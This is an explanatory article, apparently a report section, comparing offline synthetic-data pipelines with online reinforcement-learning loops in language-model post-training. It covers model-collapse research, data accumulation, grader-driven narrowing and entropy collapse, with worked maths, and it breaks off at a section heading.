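# Do the lessons of synthetic data apply to online self-improvement loops?

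## What are an offline synthetic-data pipeline and an online self-improvement loop?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then put it through post-training, a series of shorter stages that teach it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. People once wrote most of the material for those later stages, but models now write much of it, and this material is called synthetic data. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert defines the term broadly as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part. Cost explains much of the change. Lambert estimates that a human judgement about which of two answers is better costs from one dollar to more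 than ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent.

Developers train models on model-written text in two ways. In an offline pipeline, they generate the text, filter it and store it as a fixed dataset before training starts. In an online loop, the model in training writes answers, a grader scores them, the training software adjusts the model, and the adjusted model writes the next answers. Years of work with offline pipelines have produced warnings and remedies. Whether these apply to online loops depends on how the two procedures differ, and they differ in more than one way.

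### An offline pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its models, data and code, documented a complete pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, was first post-trained on about 2.3 million worked answers written by other models.

The team took prompts, the questions and requests a model has to answer, from public collections of maths problems, coding exercises, chatbot conversations and requests that test safety. Two teacher models supplied most of the answers, with QwQ-32B covering maths, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 covering chat and safety. For one large set of coding problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers to each problem, and the team kept those that passed tests written by a third model, GPT-4.1.

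The team then filtered the data. It removed incomplete reasoning, repetitive text, answers that mentioned other developers, and material with unclear licences. Many pipelines also delete duplicates, but Ai2 deliberately kept some repetition, with up to 16 different answers to the same maths or coding prompt. To keep test questions out of the training data, the team removed items that shared at least half of a benchmark question's eight-word sequences. People inspected the matches to find phrases too generic to count.

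Ai2 also trained trial models to see what each source contributed. Each trial combined a base of 100,000 examples with up to 100,000 from one source, and the team compared the benchmark scores. Ai2 then trained the real model, with two passes over the data at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment). Staff chose among the resulting checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) by benchmark scores and by reading answers to informal test questions. The final model was a weighted average of two checkpoints.

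Every answer in this procedure existed before the first update. Someone who spotted a bad source during the trials could delete it, so the student would never train on it.

### An online loop

Amazon's Rufus-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, also began with stored data, some nine million examples. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, then describe seven stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The earliest of these stages uses 121,161 problems in maths, science and logic, each with an answer that a program can check. A score of this kind is a verifiable reward. The model being trained is the policy, a term that treats it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. One round goes like this:

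1. The software draws 256 prompts.
2. The current policy writes 16 answers to each, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per answer. Each complete answer is a rollout, so a round produces 4,096 of them.
3. The grader gives each rollout 1 or 0. For maths it puts the final answer into a standard form and compares it with the stored one, for puzzles it runs a small checking script, and for science it looks for a close match of words.
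4. The software compares each score with the average of the 16 answers to the same prompt. The difference is the answer's advantage.
5. It updates the weights twice, using half of the rollouts each time, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.
6. The updated policy writes the next 4,096 answers.

Suppose that four of the 16 answers to a problem are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one of −0.25. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. Chang and colleagues therefore discarded groups in which no answer succeeded, and also those with an average above 0.8. As the policy improves, problems that it could never solve start to yield an occasional success and enter training, while problems that it has mastered drop out.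 No person makes that selection. (The team also marked down answers for running longer than the shortest correct one in their group.)

This stage raised the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 68.2 to 73.5. Scores on two years of the AIME mathematics contest fell by a little under three points, which is less than one problem out of 30 and within the noise of the test.

Much of this online loop is offline. Before the run, Chang and colleagues collected or synthesised the problems, removed duplicates and benchmark questions, and dropped every problem that another model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed to solve. They could check the questions in advance, as Ai2 checked its stored data, but not the answers, which did not yet exist.

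### The two objectives

Fine-tuning on stored answers is maximum-likelihood training:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its stored answer, $D$ is the dataset and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompt-answer pairs drawn from $D$. Training adjusts the weights to make the stored answers as probable as possible. The formula has no term for answer quality, so a wrong answer that passes the filters counts as much as a right one.

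An online loop tries to raise the average reward $r(x,y)$ of the answers that the policy itself produces. The complication is that changing the weights also changes which answers appear. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, works through the standard solution. The average reward on a prompt is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Its gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, that gradient is itself an average over the policy's own answers, and the software can estimate it by sampling. With the advantage $A$ in place of the raw reward, this gives the policy gradient:

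$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$D$ now holds only prompts, and $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the current policy generates the answer. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes this answer more probable. $A(x,y)$ sets how far to move, and a negative value reverses the direction.

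The advantage can replace the reward because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. The probabilities of all answers sum to one whatever the model's weights, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own answers is zero. (The group average includes the answer being scored, which shrinks the gradient by a constant factor, 15/16 for a group of 16.) GRPO, a widely used algorithm in this family, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. That gives a lone correct answer among 16 an advantage of nearly four, compared with about one when half are correct. Ai2 left this division out of Olmo 3's online stage.

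The zero average also means that if a model samples its own answers and weights them equally, the update is zero apart from sampling noise. In an online loop, the grader's scores give the update its direction. Maximum likelihood on a stored dataset moves the model towards the dataset, whatever it contains. If $A$ is set to 1 and the answers are drawn from the stored dataset, the policy gradient becomes the gradient of the likelihood objective.

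How far training has moved a model is usually measured by the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over outcomes $z$ drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of $q(z)/p(z)$. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value can change when they are swapped. If $q$ is a fair coin and $p$ is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51 nats, and swapping them gives 0.37 nats.

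Lambert shows that maximum likelihood training on a teacher's answers minimises the divergence from teacher to student, which heavily penalises the student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher might write. Online loops have often used the divergence to keep the policy close to a frozen copy of its starting point, subtracting a penalty as the policy moves away. Many loops for reasoning now omit this penalty. Ai2 removed it, and Chang and colleagues removed it in the reasoning stage.

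### Four differences under one label

**Whose outputs the model learns from.** Answers sampled from the current policy are on-policy data. Olmo 3's stored answers came from other models, while Rufus-Air's rollouts came from Rufus-Air itself. But offline data can also come from the model being trained. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an offline comparison in which the starting version of the model generated the stored answers. On-policy distillation trains a student on its own answers but uses feedback from another model: a fixed teacher scores each token by how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student.

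The grader may stay fixed or change during training. The program that checks maths answers for Rufus-Air applies the same rule in every round. A model that judges its own answers, as in self-rewarding language models, changes its grader with every update. *SynCo* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a loop in which one learner writes tasks and another solves them. The rule for comparing a solution with the reference answer never changes, but the set of reference answers does, as new tasks are synthesised and a separate check discards those whose answers independent solutions do not support. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats a fixed external evaluator as the dividing line between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement.

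Online and offline training differ in how many updates pass before the copy of the model that generates answers receives the new weights. Lanchantin and colleagues call this number the synchronisation interval. It is 1 for fully online training and infinity for offline training, and they also tested values in between. In practice, training labelled online can have a longer interval. The reasoning stage of Rufus-Air makes two updates per batch of answers and its coding stage makes eight, so most updates use answers from slightly older weights. The software corrects for this by comparing each answer's probability under the new and old weights, with a cap on the correction. Olmo 3's online stage sends new weights to the generating machines while they are still writing, so the start and end of one answer can come from different versions of the policy. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls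 this lag data staleness and treats it as a problem in its own right.

An offline pipeline gives people an obvious moment to inspect the data, because the dataset is stored before training starts. An online loop has no such moment by default, but its operators can create one by pausing it. During Rufus-Air's coding stage, between 11% and 28% of the answers in each batch were hitting a 64,000-token limit, so the team stopped at step 23, doubled the limit and resumed from the checkpoint. An offline pipeline can also run without inspection if a script passes the stored dataset straight to training. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the outcome, and loops without human review. Nearly all the work in their survey is of the second kind.

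### Methods between the poles

Several established methods alternate between generating and training in large blocks. In STaR (2022), a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, the developer fine-tunes on the attempts that reach the right answer, and the cycle repeats. ReST (2023) samples a whole dataset from the current policy, then fine-tunes on the part that scores above a threshold, which rises from one pass to the next. Iterative DPO (direct preference optimisation) stores pairs of answers, one better and one worse, trains the model to widen the probability gap between them, and then generates new pairs. More recently, *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) has used the same approach of alternating between generation and training. It samples four attempts per scenario from the current model, fine-tunes on those that pass a set of automatic checks, and repeats.

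At the first update of each round, keeping correct answers and maximising their likelihood is the same as following the policy gradient with a weight of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Later updates in the round gradually diverge from the policy gradient because an earlier version of the model generated the stored answers. Wrong answers don't affect the updates, except in DPO, where the worse answer of each pair does.

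| Method | Who writes the answers | Grader | Updates between refreshes | Built-in pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher answers | Other models | Fixed filters and tests | No refresh | Before training |
| STaR, ReST | The model itself | Fixed answer key or reward model | A whole round of training | Between rounds |
| Iterative DPO | The model itself | Fixed, or the model as its own judge | A whole round of training | Between rounds |
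| On-policy distillation | The model itself | Fixed teacher model | Usually one or a few | None |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The model itself | Fixed program | Usually one to eight | None |

### Three sizes of loop

"Self-improvement" can also refer to loops of very different sizes. The smallest is inside a training run, where the policy learns from answers it wrote minutes or hours earlier. In one of Ai2's main online runs, a step took about 1,000 seconds. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think was trained for 750 steps before its release, and a later version for 2,300.

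In a larger loop, one generation of models helps train the next. Ai2 had its previous model, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, write tasks about long documents, then used those tasks to train Olmo 3. Months pass between rounds of this loop, and people decide what to keep in each one.

In the largest loop, AI systems do AI research. They write the training code, run experiments and eventually design their successors. Chen and colleagues treat this loop as a separate category because the gains accumulate across many systems and methods. They cite Anthropic's report that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

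Whether the lessons of synthetic data apply is mainly a question about the smallest loop, the one within a training run. The best-known lesson, a warning about model collapse, came from experiments on successive generations of models, in which each new model was trained on the unfiltered output of the previous one.

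## What did years of training on synthetic data teach?

The worry about synthetic data began because developers train language models on text from the internet, and by 2023 models had written some of that text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what would happen once most of the training text came from earlier models. A first version of their paper introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023, and *Nature* published the final version in July 2024. The experiments from those two years are now dated, since most used models hundreds of times smaller than today's, but the arithmetic behind them still holds.

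### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early model collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has much less variety. They trace the process to three kinds of error. A finite sample misses parts of the distribution, which is enough to cause collapse on its own. A model may also lack the capacity to represent the data, and training may fail to find the best fit.

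Suppose a model only copies the frequencies in its training data. It is trained on 10,000 examples, including an unusual one that occurs once, and then generates 10,000 new examples. The chance that the unusual example is missing from the new set is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If it is missing, a second model trained on that set gives it a probability of zero, and so does every later model. If the cycle continues long enough, only one distinct example remains.

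For language models, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, they had the model generate the next 64. This gave them a synthetic dataset of the same size, on which they fine-tuned the next model, and so on for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. The model fine-tuned on real text scored 34. When each generation was trained only on synthetic text, later models did 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation, the loss was minor.

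Generating the models' text with beam search probably made the damage worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, which makes unusual wording rarer even when the model has learned it.

Alemohammad and colleagues reported a similar decline in image generators in 2023 and called it model autophagy disorder, or MAD. By 2024 the general press was reporting the warning.

### A worked example with a bell curve

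The standard illustration replaces the language model with a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only two parameters, a mean and a variance. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures variety. Each round draws $n$ numbers from the current Gaussian and fits a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood. The next round draws from the new Gaussian.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out slightly too small on average:

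$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2_{t+1} \mid \sigma^2_t\big] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\sigma^2_t$$

With $n = 100$, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance. After 100 generations 0.99^100 remains, which is about 37%.

Dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$ removes this bias, and Shumailov and colleagues used this correction. The expected variance then stays constant, but they proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Both are true because the variance grows very large in a few chains of models while it shrinks in most, which keeps the average constant. For $n = 100$, the median chain loses nearly two thirds of its variance after 100 generations with the correction, and about 87% without it.

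Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With a million numbers per generation instead of 100, the expected variance would fall by about 0.01% over the same 100 generations.

As the curve narrows, its mean also drifts away from where it began. Each generation's sample mean differs from the previous one by a small random amount, and the next generation starts from the shifted mean.

### Replacing data or adding to it

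In the Gaussian example, each generation's data replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption causes the collapse and is unrealistic, because old text stays on the internet when new text is added.

Researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it before the next model was trained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation. When they were added, the error stayed level or fell at every model size. The larger amount of data does not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers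 replaced the old data with synthetic sets that grew as large as the accumulated data.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were already synthetic. The later models needed an anchor from outside their own chain, and text from stronger models worked.

Estimating a mean shows why accumulation works. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, analyse this case exactly. Let $Y_t$ be the estimate at generation $t$ and $U_t$ the sampling noise in that generation's new batch. Count the error of the first fit, on real data, as one unit of variance. Under replacement, $Y_t = Y_{t-1} + U_t$, so every generation adds a full unit. Under accumulation, the estimate is the average of all $t$ batches. The earlier $t - 1$ batches average $Y_{t-1}$, and the new one averages $Y_{t-1} + U_t$, which gives

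$$Y_t = \frac{(t-1)\,Y_{t-1} + Y_{t-1} + U_t}{t} = Y_{t-1} + \frac{U_t}{t}$$

The old data dilute the new noise by a factor of $t$, and its variance by $t^2$. The total error is then at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.645$$

| Training data at generation *t* | Error added at generation *t* | Total after 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
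| *n* samples from the previous model | 1 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| *t* × *n* samples from the previous model | 1/*t* | 5.2 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| All earlier data plus *n* new samples | 1/*t*² | 1.63 | Stays below 1.645 |

The middle row matches the experiment in which the synthetic set grew but the old data was discarded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the π²/6 bound for linear regression, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended it to a large family of standard statistical models.

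Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, then returned to the settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used. For the Gaussian they proved that, with accumulation, the expected variance settles at

$$\sigma_0^2 \cdot \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original variance. For $n = 100$ this is 98.4% of the original, where replacement leaves 37% after 100 generations and in the end nothing. They found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples per generation. They also tried a compromise in which all data stay available but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. Errors then rose further than with full accumulation, and usually levelled off.

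Accumulating data limits the damage but doesn't improve the model. In the mean-estimation example, a learner that ignored every synthetic batch would have an error of 1 instead of 1.645. To improve, the chain needs new information. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculated how much fresh real data helps in a simple model of next-token prediction. With 100 samples per round and no real data after the first round, the error climbs to 100 times its starting value. It levels off at about five times the starting value if a tenth of each round is fresh real data, and at about 1.3 times if half is. If the rounds also grow in size, any fixed share of fresh data eventually brings the error down to zero. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a criterion for avoiding collapse in the Gaussian case even as the share of real data shrinks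 to zero.

Rare cases can be lost even when data accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on images of faces. With accumulated data, the later generators still varied the main features, such as gender, but stopped producing glasses and other accessories.

### How a small synthetic share can stall progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier result by asking something else. They did not follow a chain of generations. They mixed real and synthetic examples in one training set and asked whether more data would keep improving the model. For linear regression with plenty of data, the test error is approximately

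$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of input features, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the labels and $p$ the synthetic share. The term $c^2$ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels is from the true one. Only the first part shrinks as the dataset grows. If the synthetic examples are wrong in a consistent way, a larger dataset with the same mix repeats the error more often, and the model learns it.

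The formula has no safe threshold for the share of synthetic data. The abstract mentions shares as small as 1%, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result as 0.1%. But the error floor can be very low, so "collapse" is a strong word for it. With a share of 1%, $c^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the floor is 0.0001. A problem with 100 features needs a million examples before ordinary sampling error is that small.

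Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and good synthetic stories. The synthetic stories slowed the models' improvement. The researchers expected a plateau at larger scales, but the experiment did not reach one.

This result is compatible with the finding that any fixed share of fresh data is enough if the rounds grow, because the two assume different sources of synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues' formula assumes a source with a fixed error, which applies to a developer who generates a dataset once and keeps adding to it from the same flawed source. Bakshi and Chakraborty let the latest model generate the data, so the source improves as the model does.

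### What counts as collapse

By 2025 researchers were drawing opposite conclusions from the same graph. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some papers defined it as any rise in error compared with training on real data. Others defined it as error that grows without limit, a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, a change in how performance scales with data, or the appearance of invented data.

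Alemohammad and colleagues trained a generator of face images on a growing mix of real and synthetic pictures. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the error had gone up, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had levelled off.

Definitions also shifted within single papers. Shumailov and colleagues define collapse as the loss of rare cases and of variety, but one of their theorems shows that the distance between the fitted and the original Gaussian grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the wandering mean causes that growth, while the shrinking variance contributes only a bounded amount.

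Schaeffer and colleagues also asked how long collapse would take. In the model that copies frequencies, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. They estimate that with the amount of text on the internet, people could train trillions of models before noticing collapse. By this estimate, total collapse is a remote concern, but some rare cases disappear in the first generation. The researchers forecast that under realistic conditions error will not explode but models will lose some rare material, though they could not say how much or how fast.

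Three of the four authors had also worked on the accumulation papers, so they were judging a dispute in which they had taken part. They judged realism by how developers pretrain new models on web text. They set aside a stability result by Bertrand and colleagues, which requires each model to start from the previous one's weights, because no frontier developer was known to pretrain that way. An online loop, however, updates the same weights throughout.

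The vocabulary remains unsettled. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

### A test on OLMo 2

The original warning was open to doubt because it came from small models and artificial set-ups. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) repeated the bare loop with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In each round the current model wrote a billion tokens, and the researchers continued its training on them. They varied how much real text the model received before it began each passage: none, 3 tokens or 64 tokens. After three rounds the average scores on six benchmarks were as follows.

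| Real text before each passage | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no self-training | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| None | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| 3 tokens | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| 64 tokens | 59.0 | 63.6 |

Performance fell in all six runs, and perplexity on the original training text was also worse at the end. The researchers tested filtering for only one round, on the smaller model. The model generated three billion tokens, and they kept a third of them, those with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, so the best filter only matched the starting model.

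A control run ruled out the training settings as the cause. Training on a billion tokens of real text from the next stage of OLMo 2's training raised the 7B model to 60.6 and left the 13B model at 65.3. Nakamura and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare synthetic passages with original ones. When the 7B model wrote without a prefix, GPT-4o preferred the original in 86% of cases after one round and 98% after three.

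These declines of one or two points leave the model far from useless, and three rounds are too few to show whether they would level off. It is also unclear whether a loss of rare cases caused them. The researchers found no consistent link between the scores and how varied each synthetic dataset was, and they attribute the declines to the quality of the text.

When a model learns equally from everything it writes, its performance should fall or at best stay the same, because the average first update is zero. Filtering by perplexity did not change this much, because the scores came from the model being trained. They measured how probable each passage was under that model and gave no information about whether it was correct.

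### Why synthetic data nevertheless work

Developers use synthetic data on a large scale with good results, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3 Think. NVIDIA uses synthetic personas in training its Nemotron models, and its *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) is a framework for generating synthetic data.

Nakamura and colleagues reconcile the two findings by arguing that successful pipelines bring in intelligence from outside the model, through careful prompts, selection and filtering designed by people. Often the text also comes from a more capable model. Ai2 did all of this for Olmo 3, choosing the prompts and teacher models and running tests on coding answers. NVIDIA matches some of its personas to real-world distributions, which adds facts about real people to the model-written data.

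The explanation fits the evidence, but Nakamura and colleagues did not test it directly. They ran the loop only without outside ingredients and compared their results with those in other groups' papers. Adding outside ingredients to the OLMo 2 loop one at a time would show which ones matter.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the same idea. It represents models and data sources as points, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. A source that never changes, such as a collection of human text or a frozen teacher, is stable. A model that learns only from itself is unstable, and its errors grow from round to round. The paper proves, for linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, that a model collapses if it takes data from such an unstable source, directly or through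 other models, even if it also learns from a frozen teacher. A student trained only on a frozen teacher's synthetic data does not collapse, and neither does a student trained only on that student's data.

On this account, the synthetic share of a dataset is a poor guide to its risk. The OLMo 2 loop and the Olmo 3 pipeline both trained on model-written text, but the OLMo 2 text came from a model that was changing in response to its own output, while the Olmo 3 text came from models that stayed fixed. The theory covers learners that copy their sources. It includes no grader, so a model has no way to learn that one of its own answers is better than another.

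### Five candidate lessons

Researchers and developers drew these lessons from stored datasets, mostly with models that learned by imitation.

1. Copying loses rare cases. This is the part of the original warning that survived the dispute, although the OLMo 2 study shows that a model can get worse for other reasons.
2. Keep outside data in the mix. Old data stop errors from growing without limit, and only new information makes the model better.
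3. Check the data with something outside the model. Later theory asks how good the check has to be, and an imperfect one can be enough.
4. Students inherit traits of their teachers that the data do not visibly show. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the best-known case, called subliminal learning, in which a model came to prefer owls after training on unrelated data from an owl-preferring copy of the same base model.
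5. The alarming results came from set-ups that practice avoided. Developers kept their old data, borrowed from stronger models and filtered what they used, so predictions based on the bare loop did not describe their models.

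## Does model collapse happen when a model learns from rewards?

Reinforcement learning often narrows the range of answers a model gives, mostly because training removes the answers that score badly. This differs from the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described, in which a model copies its own output and loses rare answers by chance, whether they are right or wrong. Larger samples do not stop the narrowing caused by rewards, and the model can become much better or much worse depending on the grader.

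### Drift and selection

In population genetics, a gene variant can die out through drift, when its few carriers happen to leave no offspring, or through selection, when its carriers reproduce less than others.

A model trained by likelihood on its own unfiltered answers drifts randomly. The average first update is zero, so the model changes only because each batch happens to contain slightly too many of some answers and too few of others. In an online loop, even this noise would disappear if every answer got the same score, because every advantage would be zero.

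Once the scores differ, the average update has a direction and the steps add up. A hundred random steps typically carry a model about ten step-lengths from its starting point, while a hundred steps in the same direction carry it a hundred. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, note that reinforcement learning over a fixed set of actions approximates the replicator equation, which biologists use for selection:

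$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, $R_i$ is its reward and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. Answers that score above average gain probability and the rest lose it.

### A question with three answers

Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only B is right.

First let the model copy itself. It writes 10 answers, and their frequencies become its new probabilities. B's expected share stays at 0.3, though in any one round it typically moves up or down by about 0.14. With probability 0.7^10, about 3%, none of the ten answers is B, and B is gone for good. If the copying continues, one answer eventually takes over. Because the expected shares never change, the winner is B in 30% of cases, A in 50% and C in 20%. (A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale, and *Context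 Collapse* uses martingale theory to prove when collapse occurs.)

Suppose now that a grader gives one answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. Over one unit of time, the replicator equation multiplies the rewarded answer's weight by *e*, about 2.72, relative to the others. The table shows the effect of applying this factor once per round, for a grader that rewards the right answer and for one that rewards the most common answer, which is A. It also shows the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and 1.10 nats when three are equally likely.

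| Round | B when copying (expected) | B with a correct grader | Entropy | B with a majority-vote grader | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Entropy falls under both graders, so we can't tell from falling entropy whether the model is improving. Larger samples help only with copying. With 10,000 answers per round, copying would typically move B's share by half a percentage point, but the majority-vote grader would still cut it to 0.16 in the first round. Hwang and Hwang proved that, with a reward based on agreement between answers, the policy almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start unless something pushes it to explore.

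Most real problems have many correct solutions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when a grader gives every correct solution a 1, a policy that always gives the same correct solution earns the same reward as one that spreads its probability over all of them. Ordinary policy gradients also reinforce common solutions faster than rare ones. They change an answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, at the rate $p_i(R_i - \bar{R})$. Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and all other answers are wrong. Both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.6, but the logit of the first rises three times as fast. Variety among correct answers can therefore shrink even when the grader makes no mistakes.

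### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually measure a language model's entropy over the next token, averaged over the tokens in its answers. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that without countermeasures, entropy drops sharply early in training and keeps falling. The experiments covered eleven open models and three algorithms, according to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025). In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

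The researchers fitted a simple relation between entropy $H$ and the score $R$ on held-out problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. On this curve, each further drop in entropy raises the score by less. Lowering entropy from 1 nat to 0.5 raises the score by 1.07$a$, and lowering it from 0.5 to zero raises it by only 0.65$a$. At zero entropy the score reaches its maximum, $b - a$. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point.

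The mechanism follows from a short calculation, which *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out step by step. For a small update,

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(y),\, \Delta z_y\big)$$

where $\Delta z_y$ is the change in the logit of $y$. Entropy falls when the update favours what the policy already finds probable, and rises when it favours something improbable. In the three-answer example, the covariance is 0.17 when the grader rewards A and −0.05 when it rewards B. The first small step towards B therefore raises entropy slightly, and entropy starts falling only as B becomes the favourite. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, because the tokens that earned high scores were usually ones the model already favoured.

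They proposed two remedies. Clip-Cov leaves a small share of the tokens with the highest covariance out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the model's probabilities on those tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to reproducing the work with an open-source training library, reports averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average was 45.8 with standard GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about two points with either method.

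These gains show that changing the algorithm can raise the ceiling, but not that entropy itself limits performance. Later evidence counts against an entropy limit. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods at two model sizes, and the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by score. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, against 77.2% for the best method. Even with Clip-Cov, one 7-billion-parameter run's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which researchers deliberately minimised entropy and the model improved. The fitted curve comes from runs in which nobody intervened. Entropy and score both change during such runs, so a close fit is weak evidence that one causes the other.

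*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

### The sharpening theory

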